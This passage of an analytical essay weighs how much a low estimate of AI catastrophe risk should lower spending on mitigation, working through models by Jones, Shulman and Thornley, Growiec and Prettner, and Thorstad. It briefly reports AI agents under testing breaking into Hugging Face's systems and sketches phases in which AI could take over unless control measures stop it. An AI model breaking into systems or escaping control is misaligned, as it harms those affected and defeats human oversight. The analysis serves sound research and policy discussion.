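Each doubling of total effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. That gain takes 1,000 more person-years when the total is 1,000, but 100,000 more when the total is 100,000.

Cotton-Barratt makes a similar argument about whole fields of research. If a field has roughly the same number of problems at each level of difficulty, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average, each doubling of resources yields roughly the same benefit. He points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly, while the resources used to develop them have grown exponentially.

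The rule fails where we know how hard a task is. For example, we can estimate what it would take to give every child a laptop, and the last million laptops are as useful as the first. The rule also fails if the problem might be impossible to solve, or if a large part of the work is predictable and has to be done first.

Suppose the baseline risk of AI catastrophe is 2% and each doubling of effort removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Adding 100 people to a field of 1,000 would save about 2.4 million lives in expectation, while adding them to a field of 100,000 would save about 25,000. The risk is the same in both cases, but the value of the extra work differs by a factor of almost 100.

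People who compare causes often use a framework that divides the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

- Importance is the value gained for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the per cent increase in resources that an extra dollar provides.

Multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the value of an extra dollar spent on it. The EA Forum's *Tractability* describes the second factor as how far a given increase in resources would solve a problem. A low baseline risk reduces importance but does not by itself change the other two factors. Suppose one danger has a 10% risk and $10 billion of funding, and another has a 1% risk and $100 million. If doubling the funding removes the same share of each risk, an extra dollar does ten times as much good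 against the smaller danger.

Whether low tractability could cancel that advantage depends on how low it is. If one problem is a tenth as tractable as another, people would need to double the resources spent on it about ten times, a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling achieves on the other. That might be true of a problem that can't be solved, or that nobody knows how to begin solving.

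Someone can also become less worried about AI risk and still want much more work on reducing it. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that aligning even superhuman AI might not be extremely hard, and guesses that researchers are 10% to 20% of the way there. But it expects superhuman AI to arrive before they finish, so it proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate.

### Work that other people would have done

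We have to measure r against what would have happened without the work, including what other people would have done instead. An essay from September 2026, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, argues that much safety work adds little by this standard, and that some may do harm.

The first part of the argument is that AI companies have a commercial reason to spend money on safety, because accidents damage their reputations and can lead to lawsuits or regulation. A company will keep spending until another dollar on safety brings in no more than another dollar on making its AI more capable. If a charity pays for work the company would have funded anyway, the company can spend the savings elsewhere, probably on racing its competitors, and the charity's impact is roughly zero or slightly negative. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives the premise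 some support, reporting that AI companies themselves increasingly do the work of making models safe, where universities might once have done it.

The second part is about warning signs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as OpenAI described in a technical report that August. According to the essay, the incident gave companies much stronger incentives to invest in safety. The author thinks this works like a thermostat: visible failures make people aware of the risk, which leads to more safety work and then to fewer visible failures, after which awareness and effort decline. Outside work that prevents visible failures may therefore replace work that the failures would have prompted.

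The argument that mitigation work could be harmful requires a further premise, that safety will probably be inadequate by the time AI systems are able to take over the world. Someone who expects this might hope for large but survivable incidents before then, because they could lead to an international treaty. Work that prevents those incidents would make the treaty less likely.

The author divides the future into three phases to decide which work to fund. In the first, AI systems can't take over even if nobody restrains them. In the second, they could take over, but control measures, which limit and monitor AI systems that may not share our goals, still stop them. In the third, control no longer works, and safety depends on the systems having acceptable goals. The author would hold back control measures in the first phase, so that failures stay visible, and use them in the second. The author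 would also fund political advocacy, ambitious alignment research, and ways to check that countries comply with a treaty, since none of these hides warning signs.

Suppose the baseline risk is 2%, and a team's work would lower it by 0.1 percentage points if nobody else did anything similar. If companies would have done four fifths of that work anyway, the team removes only 0.02 points. Now suppose the team's contribution also prevents some public incidents, which makes a new law three percentage points less likely to pass. If that law would have lowered the risk by one point, its reduced chance of passing adds back 0.03 points, so the team has raised the risk by 0.01 points overall. If the law had become only one percentage point less likely to pass, the team would have lowered the risk by 0.01 points.

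The essay accepts several limits on this argument. Safety staff who care about catastrophe may do better work than a company would otherwise get, and may stop it from hiding problems instead of fixing them. The thermostat can be slow and overshoot. Small incidents might also prompt enough safety work to prevent the large ones that would have led to a treaty, so suppressing the small ones may do little harm. The recommended alternative, political advocacy, can also be offset, because technology companies can respond with more lobbying. The author replies that this would at least cost them money, and that the public doesn't trust them.

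Warning signs may also help less than the argument needs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster harms leaders and followers alike, so expecting a worse one doesn't change a competitor's decision about whether to move first. A competitor that trusts its own system more than its rival's might even speed up after a warning. In this model, an incident slows the race only if it leads to something that changes the competitors' rewards, such as liability for damage. This is consistent with companies spending more on safety after an incident, but it makes the treaty harder to count on.

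People can also learn from failures that are contained. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations keep systems for reporting incidents, learning from near misses and allowing independent scrutiny. A company that contained a dangerous agent and published what happened would provide a warning at much lower risk. The essay's worry would then apply mainly to companies that do not disclose such incidents.

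The argument's claim about replacement may be stronger for someone who thinks the risk is low because they expect companies to do the work anyway. The claim about harm is weaker for people with low estimates, because it assumes that safety will probably be inadequate when it matters most, and someone who puts the risk at 1% doesn't usually think that.

### Safety measures that postpone failure

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety work could be harmful for another reason. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

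Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

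It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. They compare the problem to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. AI might help with safety too, but even if protection kept pace with danger on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous once the systems were powerful enough.

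Others may accept that failure is certain but try to limit the damage, like someone putting a net under the climber. The philosophers answer that such measures depend on the same fallible people, and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could use them both to avoid falling and to slow her fall.

The most important objection is that the first failure is only part of what happens. The paper considers a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. The philosophers reply that the town's fate may not be settled, since the attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself.

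That reply depends on people learning from an early failure and acting on the lessons. Elsewhere in the paper, the philosophers doubt that institutions can apply such lessons quickly enough to keep up with AI. If they can't, an early failure does little to prevent a later one, so there is much less to gain by letting the early one happen. Unlike the climber's fall, which ends her climb, an accident that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development.

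Suppose there is a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people, and some safety work would halve that risk. The work would also prevent an earlier accident that is otherwise certain to kill a million people. With the work, expected deaths are 0.5% of 8.2 billion, or 41 million. Without it, the accident kills a million people, and the 1% risk adds 82 million expected deaths if nothing changes. Allowing the accident leads to fewer expected deaths only if it has more than about a 51% chance of making people change course so thoroughly that the later catastrophe can't happen.

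Readers of a forum post about Cappelen and colleagues' argument were divided. One admitted that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods, while another asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. A third objected that it overlooked a central proposal in AI safety, to pause or halt development. The third premise doesn't apply to a pause, because a pause stops AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their argument. So even if all four premises are true of safety measures that let AI become more powerful, they give no reason to oppose measures that prevent it.

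## What a small risk is worth to people now alive

The simplest way to value an estimated reduction in risk is to count only people now alive. In the example from Gowers, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million lives in expectation. A hypothetical programme that cost $10 billion and lowered the risk by 0.01 points would save 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each.

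That is three times the $4,000 it takes the malaria charity mentioned earlier to save a life, so a donor who only wants to save as many lives as possible should prefer the charity. But American government agencies consider it worth spending around $10 million to prevent one death. At that price, the programme needs to save only 1,000 lives to justify its cost. To do that, it has to lower the risk by about one in eight million if everyone in the world counts, or by one in 330,000 (0.0003 percentage points) if only the 330 million people in the United States count.

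### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million figure is a value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and eliminating that risk would prevent one death on average. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, which doesn't require putting a price on any particular person's life.

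*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes two main ways to estimate the value people place on a small reduction in their risk of death. Economists can ask people what they would pay, or they can look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

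The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied these values to AI in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP because of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

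The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire 1% risk. Mitigation spending might remove only part of it, so Jones built a model that accounts for how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### Jones's model of mitigation spending

The model has one person, who stands for the whole population, and one period of danger, which lasts ten years in the main case. The person has an income y, spends x on mitigation and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x). If it doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life, which has value V. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

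u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c = y − x.

Here u(c) is the welfare that consumption brings, and β makes later welfare count slightly less than present welfare. Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx).

The parameters are:

- δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%.
- φ is the share of the risk that money could ever remove. Jones sets it at one half, so at least 0.5% remains however much people spend.
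- N is the number of people who each spend x, so Nx is total spending.
- α is how quickly spending works. Jones chooses it by assuming that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

With these values, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

The person should keep spending until the welfare lost by giving up one more dollar equals the value of the risk that the dollar removes. In symbols, this first-order condition is

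u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV,

where u′(c) is the welfare from an extra dollar of consumption and −δ′(x) is the risk that an extra dollar removes. Putting in the formula for δ(x) and rearranging gives

exp(αNx) = αNφδ0 × βV/u′(c).

The last term, βV/u′(c), is the value of a life in units of consumption. Jones starts with $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones reduces the 180 to roughly 120 because the danger comes at the end of the decade, when a person who is now 40 has about 30 years left instead of 40. As x rises, the left side of the equation grows, because each further dollar removes less risk. The right side shrinks, because people who have already given up a lot of consumption are less willing to give up more. The best level of spending is where the two sides are equal.

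At a 1% baseline risk, the best level of spending on mitigation is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It drops to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, or if the risk stays at 1% but a life is valued at $5 million instead of $10 million. If the danger is 20 years away, the best level is 10.2% a year, because the spending can be spread over more years.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The baseline risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and exactly zero in 33.1%. The abstract of Jones's published chapter emphasises that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases, but the simulations in which optimal spending was zero matter more for somebody with a low estimate of the risk.

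### When spending nothing is best

A person should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. We can find when this happens by setting x to zero, which gives

αNφδ0 × βV/u′(y) < 1.

At baseline values, φ is 0.5 and the value of a life is about 120. If the period lasts T years and a year's GDP removes a share ξ of the removable risk, then αN is −T·ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.93 for ten years and one half. Jones approximates it as ξT, which is 5. The risk below which spending nothing is best is therefore

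1 / (5 × 0.5 × 120) = 0.33%

with the approximation, or

1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × 120) = 0.24%

with the exact term. Jones himself notes that optimal spending would be zero at a baseline risk of 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is only just above the threshold, and much of the range that counts as low is below it.

This threshold, which seems to favour the sceptic, depends on what the first dollar achieves, and Jones had no data on that. He assumed how much risk would be removed by spending an entire year's GDP, about $28 trillion, and the shape of his curve then determines the return on the first dollar. At a 1% baseline risk, the first $10 billion would remove about 0.00012 percentage points. The programme at the start of this section removed about 80 times as much for the same money. If the first dollars were 80 times as productive as Jones assumes, the threshold would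 fall from 0.24% to about 0.003%.

Early spending may well reduce risk much more than his curve implies. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, each doubling of resources brings roughly the same benefit, so the first few billion dollars achieve far more than the same sum added to trillions. A person could accept that spending a year's GDP would only halve the removable risk and still think the first $10 billion would be very well spent.

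### A problem with the units

The case for spending is also weaker because the model recommends spending more than the reduction in risk is worth. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and lower their risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000. Yet the model's solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000.

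The cause appears to be a mismatch between years and decades. When Jones calculates how far spending lowers the risk, x is a share of ten years' income, but he measures the value of a life in single years of consumption. His calculation therefore includes the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If we put both in the same units, the right side of the equation becomes ten times smaller, and the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. The first two figures in the middle column below are Jones's, and the rest follow from his formula.

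| Baseline risk | Optimal share of GDP, Jones's calculation | Optimal share of GDP, same units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The threshold for spending anything rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%, and the share of simulations in which spending nothing is best must rise too. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 15.8% as the right response to a 1% risk.

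Smaller sums are easier to defend. Jones ends his slides by saying that $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, is straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, that spending would have to save 10,000 American lives to be worthwhile, by lowering the risk by 0.003 percentage points. If the risk starts at 1%, Jones's curve implies a reduction of about 0.0012 points, which is too small. The spending would be justified if early work were two and a half times as productive as he assumes. Even on his assumptions, it would save about 100,000 lives worldwide in expectation, at $1 million each, so a government that gave some weight to foreigners might approve it anyway.

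### Extinction risk and faster growth

Jones asked how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether to build it at all. They are concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. They divide the future using four probabilities:

- p1 is the chance that such AI arrives.
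- p2 is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p3 is the chance that, having taken over, it has goals that conflict with human welfare.
- p4 is the chance that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong.

The chance of doom is then

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4.

In the model, catastrophe can happen only if AI takes over. The fastest growth also requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and might grow at 30% a year after a successful one. An imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare has to decide whether the faster growth is worth the risk of catastrophe.

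How much extinction risk the planner would accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, θ. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. If θ is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling, and people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept, given 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year.

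| θ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(One sentence in the April 2026 version mistakenly gives 0.0028% for the third row; the paper's table and closing discussion both give 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner think 1.5 is realistic. At that value, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

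The 0.28% figure is insecure because it depends heavily on the assumed minimum consumption needed to survive. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as though a person could live on about a dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, people would then already have over 99% of the highest possible welfare, so even enormous growth could add almost nothing. A year of life would also be worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a ratio of about six in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides dated 2023 that respond to Jones's 2025 paper. Changing only the survival minimum to match a ratio of six raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

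Lashkari also gives a reason to doubt a θ of 1.5. Studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income imply a θ between about 0.3 and 0.8, and the planner in the table accepts almost any risk at 0.7. Growiec and Prettner cite other evidence for higher values of θ, and they warn that nobody knows whether an estimate based on individuals' choices applies to the survival of humanity.

They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe for certain. For this they set θ at 1, which makes the planner more willing to take risks. To avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever.

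Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at the estimates of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. But that result assumes that AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of later extinction. To match LeCun's overall figure, they also need a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance that it takes over. They stress that all these numbers are their own illustrations and not his. Including the chances of arrival and takeover makes the risk 200 times smaller. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would then pay about 0.14% of consumption a year.

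Removing a 0.01% risk entirely would still be worth roughly $100 billion. That is 0.14% of annual world consumption, if the world consumes about three quarters of the $100 trillion it produces each year.

### Ordinary government accounting

Shulman and Thornley apply the rules that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution, instead of relying on imaginary planners. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They propose measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring water for new pathogens, nuclear agreements and research on AI safety. They estimate that these measures would together cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

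Because the world population is below nine billion, each American has at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if we count only them. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

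These totals are of little use for judging AI work on its own, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Under their strictest assumptions, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. How hard that is to achieve depends on the baseline risk.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe this decade | Share of it that $10 billion must remove |
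|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.001% | More than all of it |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could reject the spending only if they expected it to remove less than a sixty-fifth of the danger. At 0.01%, the programme would have to be remarkably effective to be worth the money, and at 0.001% it could not be worth the money if we count only American lives.

International agreements would make more projects worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, this is too expensive for the United States alone, but countries that shared the bill could all gain. Shulman and Thornley think governments spend too little partly because a safer world benefits everyone, while campaigners bear much of the burden themselves.

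### Whether the value of a life carries over to extinction

Surveys and wage studies measure how people respond to risks of around one in 10,000. We cannot simply scale up the results to much larger risks, because someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death probably could not pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance. The same problem affects Jones's claim that avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000, since many people do not have $100,000 (his full model allows for this by treating each further sacrifice as more painful than the last). The problem mostly disappears for small reductions in risk. A programme that lowers everybody's risk by 0.01 percentage points lowers it by one in 10,000, which is about the size of change these studies measure.

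Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. When one person dies, their children and their country usually survive. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept risks to themselves partly for this reason, and they cite an evolutionary argument that we should fear a shared risk more than an equal risk that each person faces separately. If so, the usual values are too low for extinction. But parents pay to avoid dying partly because they don't want to leave their children alone, and that reason doesn't apply if everyone dies together. In either case, each person would lose the rest of their life, which is the loss these calculations count.

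The $10 million figure is also specific to the United States. Lashkari cites research in which the value of a statistical life rises by roughly 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%, so people in poorer countries would pay much less. Multiplying $10 million by eight billion people therefore overstates what the world would be willing to pay. Many people will think it wrong to value lives by income at all, and they can use lives saved per dollar instead, as Gowers does.

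### Guesses about what the money would achieve

All these calculations need an estimate of how well mitigation works, which nobody has measured. In Jones's simplest version, spending 1% more on mitigation lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. Multiplying that effectiveness of 0.01 by the $100,000 value of avoiding a 1% risk gives spending of about $1,000 per person. Lashkari's slide shows the same calculation with two question marks over it.

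Shulman and Thornley defend their estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that differ only in the things we are uncertain about, and claim that their measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture, but the estimate is still a judgement.

Safety work reduces risk much more in a newer model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) describes an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51%. These reductions depend on numbers Gan chose for how quickly safety research lowers the danger, so they are useful for comparing ways to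 pay for safety, which was Gan's purpose, but are not evidence that safety research works that well.

The best response to this uncertainty is to ask how effective the work would have to be, as in the last table. We may not know whether spending $10 billion would remove 1%, 5% or 20% of a 0.1% risk, but the spending passes Shulman and Thornley's test at either 5% or 20%. A sceptic then has to argue that the effect is very small, or that the work does harm, for instance by preventing minor accidents that would have led to a treaty.

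Lashkari raises the possibility that people should be especially cautious when they don't know the probabilities. They might choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic probabilities they consider plausible. This favours mitigation if they are unsure only about the size of the risk. But if their most pessimistic case is a large risk that spending can't reduce, the same rule makes it look pointless to spend money on mitigation.

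### Whether there is anything worth buying

A high willingness to pay does not show that useful projects exist. People would pay a great deal to avoid ageing whether or not a cure exists. Jones ends his slides by asking what effective mitigation would be, and suggests slowing down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. Lashkari points out that most proposals would affect the development of AI itself, so they would have downsides beyond the money spent.

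Shulman and Thornley recommend funding research on making powerful AI systems do what people intend, research on how neural networks work internally, and work on rules and institutions for AI. None of these requires anyone to give up AI, although we cannot be sure how much risk they would remove.

Research to find out whether a good project exists can also be worth funding. Suppose $1 billion of research has a one in 20 chance of discovering a $10 billion programme that would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's strict assumptions, that reduction would be worth about $65 billion to Americans, or $55 billion after paying for the programme. A one in 20 chance of gaining $55 billion is worth about $2.7 billion, so the research is a good investment, provided somebody would pay for the programme if the research succeeded.

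### What people spend now

Estimates of actual spending are poor and often old. Growiec and Prettner cite about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. Shulman and Thornley put spending below $100 million a year, also based on an estimate for 2020.

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (Mint, March 2026) gives a more recent count. The research firm Glass.ai searched online profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. The count includes people who work on present harms, such as chatbots that worsen users' mental illness, so fewer than 373 may work on preventing catastrophe. But the count probably misses some safety staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all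 said the figures were too low, although none offered another number.

If each of the 373 costs $1 million a year, including computing power, the total is roughly $373 million. If the true figure were ten times higher, it would be $3.7 billion, or about 1.3% of the $285.9 billion that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for private investment in AI in the United States in 2025. Investment is also rising quickly. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reports that the consulting firm McKinsey projects $769 billion for AI infrastructure and models in 2026, based on $384 billion in the first half. For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on climate change mitigation at about 0.6% to 1.2%, apparently of GDP, which would be $170 billion to $340 billion a year.

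So the practical choice is whether to add a few billion dollars to a small budget. Jones's curve is a poor guide to that choice because he calibrated it with a guess about a whole year's GDP. AI companies have some reason to spend the money themselves but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Jones therefore asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1% tax on the whole $769 billion would raise about $7.7 billion a year, most of what Shulman and Thornley allow for a decade of work on AI safety and governance.

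## What a small risk is worth when future generations count

To count future generations as well as people now alive, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) supposes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each of them lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for every person alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. If minds can run on computers and spread through space, Bostrom's lower bound is 10⁵² lives.

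Even on the billion-year figure, removing a 0.01% risk of extinction would save a trillion lives in expectation, compared with 820,000 if we count only people now alive. So somebody whose risk estimate is at the bottom of the low range could accept Bostrom's argument and conclude that mitigation matters more than almost anything else. The argument would also justify delaying space settlement to reduce the risk. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them a few decades late would lose very little. He calculates that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

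The argument needs three assumptions:

- People who don't exist yet count as much as people who do.
- Their lives would be good.
- Humanity would last a very long time if it avoided the catastrophe in question.

The last of these depends on the level of risk, because a civilisation that escapes one danger may soon meet another.

### One century at a time

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines that assumption with a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed. Suppose each century of human life has value v, and each century carries the same risk r that humanity goes extinct from any cause. (In earlier formulas r was the reduction in risk. Here it is the risk itself, and Δ is the reduction.) A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

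v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose some work removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. If we survive the century, we get its value, v, and then face the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Added together, these come to v/r. The work raises our chance of survival by fr, so its value is

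fr × v/r = fv.

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, the work removes more of it, but the people saved probably have a shorter future, and these two effects cancel out.

If the work instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, Δ, its value is Δv/r, which is larger when the risk, r, is low. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v when it is 0.2%.

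The long-term case for mitigation can therefore be stronger for people who expect low risk in every century than for people who expect high risk, contrary to the usual inference. How much stronger depends on how hard it is to reduce a small risk. In the S-curve model described earlier, the same effort removes about the same share of any small risk, so the value of the work stays at fv. Somebody who lowered their estimate for every century from 2% to 0.2% would then have no reason to value the work less.

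Low risk becomes a clear advantage if later centuries are better than this one, perhaps because more people live in them or live better lives. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the present one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth a hundred times as much. Here is the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk:

| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
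|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Even a policy that lowered the risk in every future century would have little value on a pessimist's estimate of the risk. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five ninths of v, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v.

Mitigation still has value when risk is high. If a century holds 10 billion lives, 0.005v is 50 million lives, which is more than the 8.2 million we get for the same reduction if we count only people now alive. Thorstad disputes the claim that mitigation is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty, but he accepts that some mitigation may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

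### Low AI risk and low risk overall

The formula Δv/r depends on the risk from all causes in later centuries, and a low estimate of AI risk doesn't imply that the risk from nuclear war, engineered diseases or technologies not yet invented is also low. Suppose this century's risk differs from the risk in later centuries, q. Surviving this century is then worth v/q, so removing Δ points of AI risk is worth about Δv/q. AI risk limits how large Δ can be, while the value of each point removed depends on q.

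| Later risk per century, all causes | Halving a 1% AI risk | Halving a 10% AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.025v | 0.25v |
| 1% | 0.5v | 5v |
| 0.01% | 50v | 500v |

Within each row, the sceptic is right that the value of the work falls in proportion to the AI risk. But the values differ between rows by a factor of up to 2,000, so someone who puts AI risk at 1% and expects a safe future afterwards should value the work far more than someone who puts it at 10% and expects constant danger.

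The reason for a low estimate therefore matters. If I think AI is safe because people usually learn to handle dangerous technology, I should probably expect low risks later too. I would have no such reason for optimism about the next invention if I thought AI was safe only because it will never be very powerful.

### The time of perils

Many people who worry about extinction think the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves and either learn to control it or perish. According to the time of perils hypothesis, risk is unusually high now and will later fall permanently to a very low level.

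A fall in risk after this century can make a modest risk now extremely important. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If v is the value of one century, surviving this century is worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v. Halving this century's risk adds one percentage point to the chance of surviving it, so the work is worth 100v. If the risk stayed at 2% in every century, the same work would be worth 0.5v.

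If the dangerous period lasts for N centuries, humanity has to survive all of them to reach safety. The value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q,

where r is the risk per century during the dangerous period and q is the risk afterwards. The second term is the better chance of reaching safety, and it shrinks as N grows. The table assumes that the work removes a tenth of this century's risk and that q is 0.01%. The 20% column gives Thorstad's figures, and the other column applies his formula to a lower risk.

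| Length of the dangerous period | 20% per century | 2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 160v | 20v |
| 10 centuries | 27v | 17v |
| 20 centuries | 3v | 14v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 7.5v |

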